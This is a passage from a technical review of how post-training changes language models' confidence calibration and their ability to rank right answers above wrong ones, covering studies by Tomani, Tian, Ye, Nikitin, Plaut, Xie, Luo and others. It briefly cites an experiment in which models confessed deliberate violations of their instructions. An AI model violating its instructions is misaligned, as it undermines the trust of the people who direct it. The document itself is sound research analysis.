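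In a third test, Tomani and colleagues gave the 7-billion-parameter models prompts designed to provoke harmful responses and checked whether safe responses scored higher than unsafe ones. On the AutoDAN prompts, the AUROC of sequence likelihood was 0.54 for the base model and 0.99 for the RLHF model. Vicuna, a version of Llama 2 with supervised fine-tuning but no RLHF, reached 0.68. They describe the increase as greater awareness of uncertainty about safety.

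A simpler explanation may be that the score detects familiar phrases. The RLHF model responded safely to about 92% of these prompts, and many of those responses were probably stock refusals, which a model can write with very high probability. The result shows that post-training can create a useful ranking, but not whether the score can separate the model's right factual answers from its wrong ones.

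### The accuracy-coverage area of Llama-2-70B

Tian and colleagues reached the opposite verdict on the same model family. They compared the base and chat versions of Llama-2-70B on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 from SciQ (a set of science exam questions, unrelated to SciQA) and all 817 from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. They measured confidence by agreement among ten samples, and found that RLHF generally worsened both ECE and the accuracy-coverage area. The chat model's results were:

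| Questions | ECE | Accuracy-coverage area |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.151 | 0.865 |
| SciQ | 0.266 | 0.707 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.405 | 0.407 |

Lower accuracy can shrink this area about as much as worse ranking does. Suppose that the scores of right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with the same spread.

| Accuracy | AUROC | Accuracy-coverage area |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.92 |
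| 75% | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.70 | 0.89 |

If the first row is the base model, a drop of five percentage points in accuracy reduces the area almost as much as a drop of 0.10 in AUROC. The chat model's confidence was therefore generally less useful for deciding which answers to accept, but this comparison does not establish that the ranking got worse.

Using ten samples creates a second problem. Suppose the base model gives its leading answer a probability of 0.95 on one question and 0.85 on another, with the remaining probability on a single alternative. All ten samples agree 60% of the time on the first question and 20% of the time on the second, so the sampled confidence usually ranks the first question higher. Now suppose post-training sharpens the probabilities by cubing and renormalising them. They become 0.9999 and 0.995, and all ten samples agree 99.9% of the time on the first question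 and 95% on the second. The two questions now almost always tie. The AUROC for telling them apart by their samples falls from 0.76 to 0.53, even though the model's probabilities still rank them correctly.

Using Llama 2's token probabilities directly would have avoided this problem, and anyone can obtain them. Drawing more samples would also reduce the ties, but at probabilities this close to 1, each question would need hundreds of samples.

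### Larger prediction sets

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification*, used a measure that overconfidence alone should affect much less. Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers to each question, with a guarantee about how often the sets include the right one. In its simplest version, the procedure is:

1. On questions with known answers, record the probability that the model gives to the right option.
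2. Find the threshold that 90% of these probabilities reach.
3. On each new question, keep every option whose probability reaches the threshold.

A model with less useful probabilities needs a lower threshold, so it keeps more wrong options and its sets are larger. Ye and colleagues prepared 10,000 questions for each of five tasks, including general knowledge, reading comprehension and choosing a summary. They fitted the threshold on half of the questions and measured the sets on the rest. They averaged the results from this version with those from a second one, which adds up the probabilities starting with the most likely option.

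They tested each chat model twice, once with its chat template and once with the same plain prompt as the base model.

| Family | Chat template | Same prompt as base |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B to 70B | Lower accuracy, larger sets | Higher accuracy except at 70B, larger sets |
| Yi | Lower accuracy, larger sets | Lower accuracy, larger sets |
| DeepSeek | Higher accuracy, larger sets | Higher accuracy, larger sets for the 7B model |
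| Falcon | Larger sets | Higher accuracy, larger sets |

The most informative cases are those where the chat model was more accurate but still had larger prediction sets, because lower accuracy can't explain them. Overconfidence isn't an obvious explanation either. In its simplest form, overconfidence applies the same increasing function to all the option probabilities, which moves the threshold with them and leaves the sets unchanged. Changing the temperature can alter the sets, because it also changes how options compare across questions. But when Ye and colleagues varied the temperature of another model, InternLM-7B, from 0.2 to 10, the average set size stayed fairly stable.

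The sets measure a different kind of ranking from the AUROC of a model's answers, however. There were six options per question, one right and five wrong. If *F* is the share of all wrong options that reach the threshold, then

$$\text{average set size} \approx 0.9 + 5F$$

This is one point, at a hit rate of 90%, on an ROC curve for the ranking of every option of every question, not just the model's chosen answers. For example, Llama-2-13B had an average set size of 2.73 on the general knowledge questions with the simplest version, so about 37% of the wrong options reached the threshold.

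Because all these models were right less than 90% of the time on most tasks, the threshold depended on the probability they gave to the right option when they chose a wrong one. A chat model that gives almost no probability to its second choice will have large prediction sets, even if its first-choice probabilities rank right answers above wrong ones well. Selective prediction uses only the first choice, so it might not be affected at all.

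Ye and colleagues also added "I don't know" and "None of the above" to every question, and neither was ever the right answer. Post-training may have made a chat model more likely to choose "I don't know", which would enlarge its sets without affecting how it ranks the original options. Reporting how often each option entered the sets would show whether this happened. Without those figures, the study is good evidence that post-training reduced the information in the option probabilities, but weaker evidence that it reduced the information about which answers were wrong.

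### Likelihoods and counts

In *Kernel Language Entropy*, Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed a score that measures how similar a model's sampled answers are in meaning. They tested it on 12 models and five datasets, which gave 60 combinations. The models were the base and instruct versions of Llama 2 in three sizes, Falcon in two sizes, and Mistral 7B.

When Nikitin and colleagues separated the base models from the instruct models, the scores that use token likelihoods did relatively better on the base models. For the instruct models, ordinary semantic entropy did worse than a discrete version that replaces the likelihoods with the share of samples that have each meaning. They suggest that instruction tuning made the likelihoods less well calibrated.

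That is plausible, because semantic entropy combines the likelihoods of several responses before it ranks the questions, and even simply sharpening the likelihoods can change the ranking. But the finding compares the two scores within each kind of model, so the discrete version could do better on instruct models even if both scores had improved since the base model.

For Llama 2 70B Chat and Falcon 40B Instruct, the AUROCs of the two versions of semantic entropy differed by at most 0.01 on each of the five datasets. The discrete version had the higher AUROC often enough across the instruct models for the difference to be statistically significant, but a user would hardly notice it.

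### Confidence in computer code

Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, avoided some of the earlier problems. They tested models on MBPP+, a set of 378 short Python tasks, and counted a program as right if it passed its task's tests. This grading doesn't depend on wording, although tests can miss bugs. They averaged token probabilities over the program, so a longer program doesn't automatically get a lower score. They also computed confidence intervals for the change in AUROC by repeatedly resampling the tasks and comparing both versions of each model on the same sample.

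| Model and score | Base AUROC | Instruct AUROC | Change, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCoder, average confidence | 0.523 | 0.509 | −0.014 (−0.091 to 0.065) |
| OpenCoder, average entropy | 0.492 | 0.524 | +0.032 (−0.047 to 0.114) |
| DeepSeek-Coder, average confidence | 0.439 | 0.565 | +0.126 (0.045 to 0.209) |
| DeepSeek-Coder, average entropy | 0.442 | 0.567 | +0.126 (0.044 to 0.208) |

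Both models became more certain about programs that failed. OpenCoder's average confidence in its failing programs rose from 0.87 to 0.92, and its average per-token entropy fell by half. Its confidence in working programs rose by a similar amount, so the ranking barely changed.

The interval for OpenCoder is wide, though, and includes a loss of 0.09, which would matter if the base model had ranked its answers well. But its ranking was already at chance, so the test could hardly have detected a loss of self-knowledge even with many more tasks.

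DeepSeek-Coder's improvement is statistically clear, but instruction tuning may have changed the direction of the relationship between confidence and correctness more than its strength. The base model's AUROC of 0.44 means that it tended to be more confident in programs that failed, possibly because a model can easily predict boilerplate or repetitive code whether or not it solves the task. Reversing the base model's ranking would give an AUROC of 0.56, almost the same as the instruct model's 0.57. The change is still an improvement in practice, because a user would normally trust the program the model was more confident in, which would have been a mistake with the base model.

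These scores don't rank programs well for either version of either model. Rathnasuriya and Yang got better rankings for the instruct models with scores based on sampling up to ten programs per task. The best AUROC was 0.70 for DeepSeek-Coder and 0.66 for OpenCoder. These are the highest of 17 scores, so they are probably a little too high, but they suggest that the models' outputs contain much information about their errors that average confidence misses. The comparison with the base models didn't include the sampled scores.

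Rathnasuriya and Yang also recalibrated the instruct models' confidence and compared the result with a constant forecast of the pass rate *p*. The Brier skill score is

$$\mathrm{BSS} = 1 - \frac{\text{Brier}}{p(1-p)}$$

A constant forecast of *p* has a skill score of 0. With ideal recalibration, the skill score is resolution divided by uncertainty, so it measures how much useful information the confidence contains. Platt scaling was fitted on 80% of the programs and tested on the other 20%, in each of five rotating splits.

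| Model on MBPP+ | Pass rate | Brier score before | Brier score after | Constant forecast | Skill score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama | 46.0% | 0.459 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.001 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 66.1% | 0.300 | 0.224 | 0.224 | 0.001 |
| OpenCoder | 71.2% | 0.250 | 0.205 | 0.205 | 0.000 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 65.9% | 0.273 | 0.223 | 0.225 | 0.010 |

Recalibration nearly halved CodeLlama's Brier score but left its confidence almost useless, much like model C's. The highest skill score on MBPP+ was 0.041, for Qwen2.5-Coder with isotonic regression and a confidence measure based on its least confident tokens. On BigCodeBench, a harder set of tasks that use many software libraries, CodeLlama's Brier score fell from 0.856 to 0.061, again about the same as a constant forecast's score.

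Rescaling can correct this overconfidence without making the confidence useful. The base versions of OpenCoder and DeepSeek-Coder ranked their programs no better than the post-trained versions did, so this result doesn't show that post-training removed information about which programs were correct. Recalibrating the base models' scores would probably have helped little too.

### Why the studies disagree

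Differences in method can affect AUROC more than post-training does. On TriviaQA, Tomani and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.82 for the predictive entropy of the Llama 2 RLHF model, while Nikitin and colleagues report 0.61 for Llama 2 70B Chat. This gap of 0.21 is larger than any change between base and RLHF models in Tomani and colleagues' table. Nikitin and colleagues asked for a short but complete sentence and used another language model to grade the answers, so both the wording and the errors were different. The two Llama 2 models may also differ in size.

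The RLHF model's area under the accuracy-coverage curve on TriviaQA also differed, at 0.94 for Tomani and colleagues and 0.865 for Tian and colleagues. Because results for similar models vary this much between studies, only comparisons within a study are of much use for judging the effect of post-training, and even those can be biased if the prompt or the grading favours one version of the model.

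The effect of post-training on ranking also depends on the type of score. RLHF seems to have made the likelihood of a single response more useful, probably in part because chat models stop when they have finished answering. Semantic entropy depends less on wording, and its average AUROC hardly changed. Ties alone can make the share of samples that agree worse at ranking answers. Prediction sets depend on the probabilities of answers the model didn't choose, which other scores may ignore. These differences can all appear in the same model.

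A better test would give both versions the same fixed answers and measure how well their probabilities separate the right ones from the wrong ones, so that a change in the answers couldn't affect the AUROC. Laubrock uses a similar design for a different task, in which base and post-trained models classify the same texts as human or AI writing. A test of self-knowledge would also need answers that each model might plausibly have given itself. Otherwise, it would measure how well the models judge answers from another source.

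### What newer work adds

The four studies from 2023 and 2024 all tested models that are now old, mostly with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Rathnasuriya and Yang's work from October 2026 adds paired intervals and more objective grading, but its models also date from 2024 or earlier. None of these comparisons includes a recent model with long training on verifiable rewards, and such training could affect ranking differently from RLHF.

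*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports good discrimination alongside high ECE in newer instruct models, including Qwen3 and Gemma 3, and attributes the high ECE to sharpening. These results fit the optimistic view's prediction for chat models, but the models' ranking of answers, though good, may have been better before post-training.

In the table below, "older" marks models released before 2025.

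| Study | Models | Task | Score | Change in calibration or confidence | Change in ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomani and colleagues | Llama 2 (older) | Five question sets | Semantic entropy | More confident; ECE not reported | AUROC up 0.01 on average, from −0.11 to +0.11 |
| Tomani and colleagues | Llama 2 (older) | Five question sets | Sequence likelihood | More confident; ECE not reported | AUROC up 0.12 on average, from +0.07 to +0.19 |
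| Tian and colleagues | Llama-2-70B (older) | TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA | Share of ten samples | ECE generally worse | Accuracy-coverage area generally worse; AUROC not reported |
| Ye and colleagues | Llama 2, Yi, DeepSeek, Falcon (older) | Five multiple-choice tasks | Option probabilities | Not compared | Larger prediction sets in most comparisons |
| Nikitin and colleagues | Llama 2, Falcon, Mistral (older) | Five question sets | Likelihoods against sample counts | Not measured | Likelihoods relatively less useful in instruct models |
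| Rathnasuriya and Yang | OpenCoder (older) | MBPP+ | Average token confidence | More confident in failing programs | AUROC from 0.52 to 0.51, no clear change |
| Rathnasuriya and Yang | DeepSeek-Coder (older) | MBPP+ | Average token confidence | More confident in failing programs | AUROC from 0.44 to 0.57 |

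## Surveys of chat models without their base versions

Supporters of the optimistic view often cite Plaut and colleagues, who found that chat models were overconfident but still more confident in right answers than in wrong ones. They first posted the paper in February 2024. The October 2024 version covers 14 models, and the final version, from March 2025, covers 15.

### Fifteen models on five datasets

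Each model answered about 21,400 multiple-choice questions twice, once with each of two prompt wordings. The questions came from MMLU, TruthfulQA, ARC-Challenge (school science), HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) and WinoGrande (working out whom or what a sentence refers to). Plaut and colleagues calculated an AUROC for each combination of dataset and wording, then averaged them so that differences in difficulty between datasets could not inflate the result. Besides the MSP, they tested the largest logit, which is not available for OpenAI's models.

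| Chat model | Accuracy | AUROC of MSP | AUROC of largest logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29% | 0.525 | 0.513 |
| Llama 2 7B | 40% | 0.570 | 0.557 |
| Falcon 40B | 44% | 0.593 | 0.548 |
| Yi 6B | 53% | 0.666 | 0.606 |
| Mistral 7B | 56% | 0.641 | 0.635 |
| Llama 2 70B | 58% | 0.692 | 0.637 |
| Llama 3.0 8B | 59% | 0.713 | 0.689 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 0.727 | 0.671 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67% | 0.597 | 0.655 |
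| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 68% | 0.756 | – |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69% | 0.602 | 0.612 |
| Yi 34B | 70% | 0.638 | 0.646 |
| Llama 3.0 70B | 78% | 0.817 | 0.726 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 81% | 0.833 | 0.674 |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 0.842 | – |

The AUROC of the MSP rises with accuracy (correlation 0.81), but calibration error has almost no correlation with accuracy (−0.07). Plaut and colleagues therefore expect more capable models to be better at ranking right answers above wrong ones but not better calibrated, as long as developers keep fine-tuning them in the same way. The evidence that calibration won't improve is weak, because with 15 models a correlation of −0.07 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.56 to 0.46, and several of the models come from the same family.

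The correlation between accuracy and ranking also depends heavily on the weakest and strongest models. SOLAR, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mixtral and Yi 34B all have accuracies between 67% and 70%, but their AUROCs range from 0.60 to 0.76. Yi 34B is far more accurate than Yi 6B but ranks its answers slightly worse, and the same is true of Mixtral compared with Mistral 7B. Something other than accuracy clearly affects ranking, possibly the pretraining, the post-training or the choice of score. The largest logit ranks answers better than the MSP does for SOLAR, but much worse for Llama 3.1 70B.

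The results were similar under some changes of method. Adding five worked examples to the prompt lowered the AUROCs slightly. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in the response, instead of using only the answer letter, gave about the same correlation between ranking and accuracy. With this method, the models were no longer consistently overconfident, though they were still miscalibrated.

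### What the significance tests establish

For each combination of model, dataset, wording and score, Plaut and colleagues tested whether the AUROC differed from 0.5. They used the Mann–Whitney test, which compares every right answer with every wrong one. If the score is uninformative and has no ties, the measured AUROC varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{R + W + 1}{12\,R\,W}}$$

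for *R* right answers and *W* wrong ones. There were 280 tests, so at the usual 5% level about 14 would have looked significant by chance. Dividing 0.05 by 280 gives a stricter level of about 0.00018, and they rounded it down to 0.0001.

Of the 200 tests on models other than Falcon and Llama 2, 197 were significant, compared with only about half of the tests on Falcon and Llama 2 models. This is strong evidence that the better chat models have some ranking ability, but even a weak ability can produce a significant result. With 3,000 right and 3,000 wrong answers, the standard deviation of the AUROC is 0.0075, so an AUROC of 0.53 is enough to pass, though it is too low to be useful for filtering answers.

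A significant result might mean that a model ranked right and wrong answers worse than chance. Yi 34B had an average AUROC of 0.492 on WinoGrande, yet one of its two tests was significant. With about 6,000 questions, this is only possible if one of the wordings gave an AUROC well below 0.5. WinoGrande was difficult for most of the models. Their average AUROC was 0.59 there, compared with 0.74 on ARC-Challenge. Plaut and colleagues suspect that WinoGrande's deliberately tricky sentences are the reason.

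Formatting problems can also inflate measures of how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Falcon 7B at first answered many questions with only a full stop, which made its wrong answers very easy to detect. Plaut and colleagues fixed this by removing a line break from the end of its prompt. Such problems would be more common in a comparison with base models.

### Abstaining with 20 labelled questions

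Plaut and colleagues tested whether the ranking was useful by letting the models abstain. A right answer earned 1 point, an abstention earned 0, and a wrong answer lost either 1 or 2 points. If a model's confidence *p* is calibrated, answering gains *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) points on average, where *c* is the penalty for a wrong answer. This is positive when *p* is above *c*/(1 + *c*), so the best thresholds for the two penalties would be 1/2 and 2/3. Overconfident models need a higher threshold, and Plaut and colleagues chose the threshold that scored best on 20 random labelled questions.

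These are the October 2024 scores, in points per 100 questions. Each cell shows the score when the model answers every question, then the score when it abstains based on the MSP.

| Chat model | Wrong answer costs 1 | Wrong answer costs 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | −41.9 → −1.1 | −112.9 → −2.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 13.7 → 17.0 | −29.4 → −1.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 17.1 → 23.5 | −24.3 → 10.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34.5 → 38.8 | 1.7 → 27.0 |
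| Llama 3 70B | 56.8 → 56.8 | 35.2 → 46.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 73.3 → 73.6 | 60.0 → 65.2 |

The largest gains are the least impressive, because a model that never answers scores 0. Falcon 7B improved by 110 points but still scored below 0, and in the March 2025 version it abstained on 90% of the questions. A fairer baseline is the better of two scores, one for answering every question and one for answering none. With the heavier penalty, nine of the 14 models beat that baseline. GPT-3.5 Turbo beat it by 25 points and Llama 3 8B by 10, and those gains require a score that separates right answers from wrong ones.

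Llama 3.1 8B answered 77% of the ARC-Challenge questions correctly before abstention was allowed, and the chosen threshold made it abstain on 18%. Per 100 questions, it gave up about 8 right answers and avoided about 10 wrong ones. This raised its score by only 3 points with the lighter penalty (from 54.7 to 57.5), but by 13 with the heavier one (from 32.0 to 45.3).

A threshold chosen from 20 labeled questions can lower a model's score. On the same dataset, Mistral 7B abstained on 37% of the questions, and its score with the lighter penalty fell from 41.3 to 35.4. But Plaut and colleagues found that, on average across the datasets, 20 questions worked almost as well as half of all the questions, while 10 were much worse.

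### Is the ranking good enough?

Yona and colleagues consider rankings of this quality a weakness. They conjecture that models lack the ability to separate their true statements from their errors, and that most progress on factual questions has come from teaching models more facts, with little improvement in identifying gaps in their knowledge.

They support this with AUROCs from three sources. In Farquhar and colleagues' study, semantic entropy averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task. GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions, and GPT-4o-mini only 0.68 to 0.72 on biographies. Plaut and colleagues' figures are generally no higher. Nine of their 15 models average below 0.70 and the best reaches 0.84, so the two papers mainly disagree about what counts as a good AUROC.

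Yona and colleagues' best-known figure, in which cutting errors from 25% to 5% discards 52% of the right answers, comes from a simulation. They drew 25,000 confidence scores, skewed towards 1 for right answers and towards 0 for wrong ones, and calibrated them with isotonic regression. They chose the distributions to resemble results from Nakkiran and colleagues, but the resulting AUROC of 0.71 was not measured on any model. They describe it as consistent with the average in the literature, although two of their three sources give 0.79. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.71 again means losing 52% of the right answers, and 0.79 means losing 38%.

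In another respect, the figure makes the model look better than it is, because the 5% is a share of all questions, including those on which the model abstains. After discarding half of its right answers, the simulated model answers 41% of the questions, and 12% of those answers are wrong. Under the same distributions, limiting wrong answers to 5% of those the user receives would mean discarding about 97% of the right ones.

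Other parts of the argument are weaker. Yona and colleagues point to SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions, where most leading models rarely refuse to answer and make many mistakes, while the more cautious ones lose many right answers by refusing. But how often a model refuses depends on what its developers trained it to do, and it may not base its refusals on the best available confidence score. Yona and colleagues also cite an experiment in which models learned to confess deliberate violations of their instructions but not their hallucinations. The models may lack information about their errors, or the training may have failed to draw it out. Yona and colleagues consider whether better methods could extract more, but doubt that they would for rare facts.

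### What a chat model's AUROC implies about post-training

Plaut and colleagues concluded in the October 2024 version of their paper that fine-tuning distorts uncertainty information without erasing it. They kept this conclusion in the March 2025 version but undercut it by correctly conceding that their experiments included no base models and so cannot determine the effect of fine-tuning.

For base models, the conclusion relies on Kadavath and colleagues, who, according to Plaut and colleagues, examined only the calibration of the answer probabilities and not how well they rank right answers above wrong ones. Together, the two studies allow a rough comparison of calibration before and after chat training, though in different models. They provide ranking results only for chat models.

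An AUROC well above 0.5 does rule out total erasure in that model, and for most of the stronger models the evidence is overwhelming. It does not rule out a large loss. Suppose a chat model has an accuracy of 75% and an AUROC of 0.71 on 6,000 questions. Its base version, with the same accuracy, might have had any of these values:

| AUROC of the base model | AUROC of the chat model | Effect of post-training on ranking |
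|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 0.71 | None |
| 0.85 | 0.71 | Large loss |
| 0.60 | 0.71 | Gain |

The chat model's AUROC is about 24 standard deviations above chance in every row, so the significance test gives the same result each time. In the middle row, the share of right answers that a user must discard to meet Yona and colleagues' target rises from about 28% to 52%. All three rows are plausible, since the paired studies found both losses and gains.

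The correlation between AUROC and accuracy also cannot show whether post-training lowered AUROC. If post-training had lowered the AUROC of all 15 models by 0.10, the correlation would still be 0.81, because subtracting the same amount from every value leaves a correlation unchanged. The AUROCs that Yona and colleagues collected cannot show that post-training degrades the uncertainty signal either, because when a chat model ranks its answers poorly, its base model may have ranked them just as poorly.

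Surveys of chat models are better suited to practical questions, such as which confidence score to use. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues compare token probabilities with stated confidence as predictors of accuracy in seven models. Someone choosing between those two scores for a chat model doesn't need to know how its base version would have done.

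A survey can still narrow the possibilities when paired data exist for the same model. Models D and E, with AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.72, both fit the published MMLU scores of the instruct version of Llama 3.1 8B. Plaut and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.78 for this model on MMLU, which is closer to D, the case in which post-training may have left resolution intact. The comparison is loose because they ran the model in a compressed form with a different prompt, and it got only 58% of the questions right, compared with 69% in the paired study. The base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and the other 12 open models are public, so anyone could test them on the same questions, using a prompt that a base model can follow.

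## Experiments that try to restore calibration

If post-training changed only the scale of a model's confidence, a fitted rescaling should restore calibration. If it sharpened all the probabilities by the same amount, a single temperature should work for every task. Researchers have tested both predictions on chat models, with mixed results.

### One temperature for several tasks

Kadavath and colleagues tried the simplest repair, adjusting the temperature, on a model that Anthropic had trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. The model's raw probabilities were badly miscalibrated, but a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed them on three evaluations. On a two-option question, this temperature lowers a confidence of 0.99 to 0.86 and one of 0.90 to 0.71.

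The same temperature worked on all three evaluations, as would be expected if raters simply prefer text that the base model finds likely. Training would then raise every probability to the same power, and one temperature would reverse the change everywhere. Kadavath and colleagues mention a similar pattern in tests of gender bias, where RLHF models scored much like a base model run at a lower temperature. But the experiment measured only calibration, and they warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort confidence in ways that changing the temperature could not correct.

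A year later, Tian and colleagues found that temperature scaling improved calibration much less than in the earlier study. They measured the confidence of five chat models by the agreement among ten samples. Each cell shows the expected calibration error (ECE) before and after scaling.

| Chat model | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.140 → 0.097 | 0.256 → 0.180 | 0.451 → 0.317 |
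| GPT-4 | 0.078 → 0.067 | 0.219 → 0.165 | 0.445 → 0.334 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 → 0.079 | 0.216 → 0.149 | 0.432 → 0.304 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 → 0.089 | 0.181 → 0.176 | 0.409 → 0.368 |
| Llama-2-70B Chat | 0.151 → 0.124 | 0.266 → 0.189 | 0.405 → 0.361 |

The Brier scores suggest that the large errors remaining on TruthfulQA come from the repair method rather than from the irreparable damage that Kadavath and colleagues had in mind. After scaling, the scores ranged from 0.335 to 0.405. A model that gave every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy would score at most 0.25, and ideal recalibration does at least as well. So at least 0.085 of each score was miscalibration that a more flexible map could have removed.

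Sampling helps explain why adjusting the temperature could not remove the calibration error. When all ten samples agree, the estimated confidence is 1 and every other answer has a probability of 0. Changing the temperature raises these probabilities to a positive power, which leaves the zeros at zero, so the confidence stays at 1 unless the researcher first moves it slightly below 1. Isotonic regression could lower it to the accuracy of those answers.

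Temperature scaling worked better on stated percentages. When GPT-3.5 Turbo gave two guesses with a probability for each, scaling cut its ECE on TruthfulQA from 0.361 to 0.115. But the Brier score after scaling was still 0.252, so these percentages were no more useful than a constant forecast equal to the model's accuracy.

### A separate temperature for each token

A single temperature also falls short if post-training inflated confidence more on some tokens than on others. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, trained a small network to choose a temperature for every token. Adaptive temperature scaling (ATS) has three steps:

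1. The chat model processes an instruction and a written response to it.
2. At each token, an added transformer layer takes the model's last hidden state, the internal values from which it computes the logits, and outputs a number τ.
3. The method multiplies all the logits at that position by *e*<sup>τ</sup>, which is the same as using a temperature of *e*<sup>−τ</sup>.

The added layer learns from the following loss, where *y* is the token that actually came next, *p* is the scaled probability, *V* is the vocabulary and α is a weight between 0 and 1:

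$$\ell = \begin{cases} -(1-\alpha)\,\log p(y) & \text{if the model's top token is } y \\[4pt] -\dfrac{\alpha}{|V|}\displaystyle\sum_{i \in V} \log p(i) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

One experiment used a calibration loss that depends on whether the model's top token is right. If it is, the loss falls as the model becomes more confident, and otherwise the loss is lowest when all tokens are equally likely. Ordinary cross-entropy can reward higher confidence even at a token the model gets wrong. The calibration loss gave an ECE of 0.125 on MMLU, compared with 0.226 for cross-entropy.

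All tokens at one position share a temperature, so the model's answers do not change. But two questions can get different temperatures, so their order by confidence can change, which can make the ranking better or worse.

Xie and colleagues trained the layer on Alpaca GPT-4, a set of general instructions with responses written by GPT-4, and tested it on three unrelated benchmarks. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat. The last row comes from the model's accuracy on each benchmark.

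| | MMLU | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE, uncorrected | 0.298 | 0.221 | 0.507 |
| ECE, one temperature | 0.270 | 0.187 | 0.492 |
| ECE, ATS | 0.125 | 0.069 | 0.197 |
| Brier score, uncorrected | 0.313 | 0.239 | 0.480 |
| Brier score, ATS | 0.227 | 0.217 | 0.264 |
| Brier score, constant forecast | 0.249 | 0.242 | 0.218 |

ATS reduced calibration error far more than a single temperature did. This does not establish that the distortion differs too much between questions for a simple map to correct, because Xie and colleagues fitted the single temperature to all the response tokens in the instruction data. Only a small portion of such tokens carry an actual answer or fact, so the fitted temperature was unlikely to be right for the benchmarks.

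The Brier scores allow a fairer comparison. The mean of the squared gaps between confidence and accuracy is at least the square of the mean gap, so the reliability term, which ideal recalibration removes, is at least about the square of the ECE. On TriviaQA, ideal recalibration would have lowered the uncorrected score of 0.239 by at least 0.05, to at most 0.19, well below the 0.217 that ATS reached. On each of the other two benchmarks, the upper limit is about 0.22, which is slightly better than ATS on one and clearly better on the other. The original confidence therefore contained enough information to match ATS on all three benchmarks, given labels from the benchmark to recalibrate with.

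Xie and colleagues did not measure AUROC, but one of their results is weak evidence that ATS can harm the ranking. For Llama-2-13B-Chat on TriviaQA, ATS gave a slightly lower ECE than a single temperature did (0.061 against 0.065) but a worse Brier score (0.200 against 0.185).

The method also depended on the benchmarks more than its training data suggests. Raising the weight α from 0.1 to 0.6 lowered the ECE on MMLU from 0.197 to 0.113. Xie and colleagues used 0.5, after finding that 0.6 did worse on TriviaQA. Since α largely controls how far confidence falls overall, the test results helped determine the size of that drop.

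### The base model as a reference

A calibrated base model can take the place of labels. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, turned this idea into a method called Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment (DACA):

1. Give the same unlabelled questions to the base model and the chat model.
2. Keep only the questions on which both choose the same answer.
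3. Find the temperature that brings the chat model's option probabilities closest to the base model's, as measured by KL divergence.
4. Apply that temperature to the chat model on all questions.

The second step is necessary because the two models' confidences otherwise refer to different answers. Suppose the base model gives A a probability of 0.5 and B only 0.2, while the chat model chooses B with a confidence of 0.9. If the chat model is right on half of such questions, its confidence should be 0.5, but matching the base model would pull it towards 0.2. No temperature can lower the probability of the top option of four below 0.25, so the best fit for this question is an infinite temperature. A few such questions can make the fitted temperature much too high, which makes the chat model underconfident.

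Luo and colleagues state that the best temperature is infinite whenever the base model gives the chat model's answer less than an equal share of the probability. This is true with two options, but not always with more. With four options, an equal share is 0.25. If the base model gives them 0.20, 0.78, 0.01 and 0.01, and the chat model gives them 0.51, 0.47, 0.01 and 0.01, a finite temperature fits best. The reason for excluding cases where the models disagree still holds, because the base model's highest probability is for an answer that the chat model did not give.

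Excluding the questions on which the two models disagree creates a smaller bias, because an answer that both models give is more likely to be right. Suppose the base model is 70% confident on 100 questions and gets 70 of them right. The chat model gives the same answer on 80 of them, and 64 of those answers are right. DACA then fits the chat model to a confidence of 0.7 on questions where it is right 80% of the time. If the chat model gets 8 of the other 20 right, its overall accuracy is 72%. A confidence of 0.7 on all 100 questions would then look well calibrated, because underconfidence on the 80 nearly cancels overconfidence on the 20.

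In practice, DACA did about as well as temperature scaling with labels. These are average ECEs over the 57 subjects of MMLU:

| Chat model | Uncorrected | DACA, no labels | Temperature scaling with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.237 | 0.086 | 0.097 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.164 | 0.084 | 0.087 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.162 | 0.095 | 0.086 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.129 | 0.078 | 0.084 |

Much of the remaining error could be due to chance. With about 250 test questions per subject, even a perfectly calibrated model could have an ECE of about 0.06. The differences between the last two columns are therefore weak evidence that either method is better. Luo and colleagues fitted a separate temperature for each subject, so the table does not show that one temperature suits all of MMLU.

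The reference model doesn't have to be the chat model's own base model. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, DACA reduced GPT-4o's ECE from 0.212 to 0.070 with the base version of Gemma 3 12B as the reference, and to about 0.08 with two other small base models. A reference model from another company gives an independent estimate of how likely the shared answers are to be right, much as a set of labels would, but it can't be used to recover GPT-4o's confidence before post-training.

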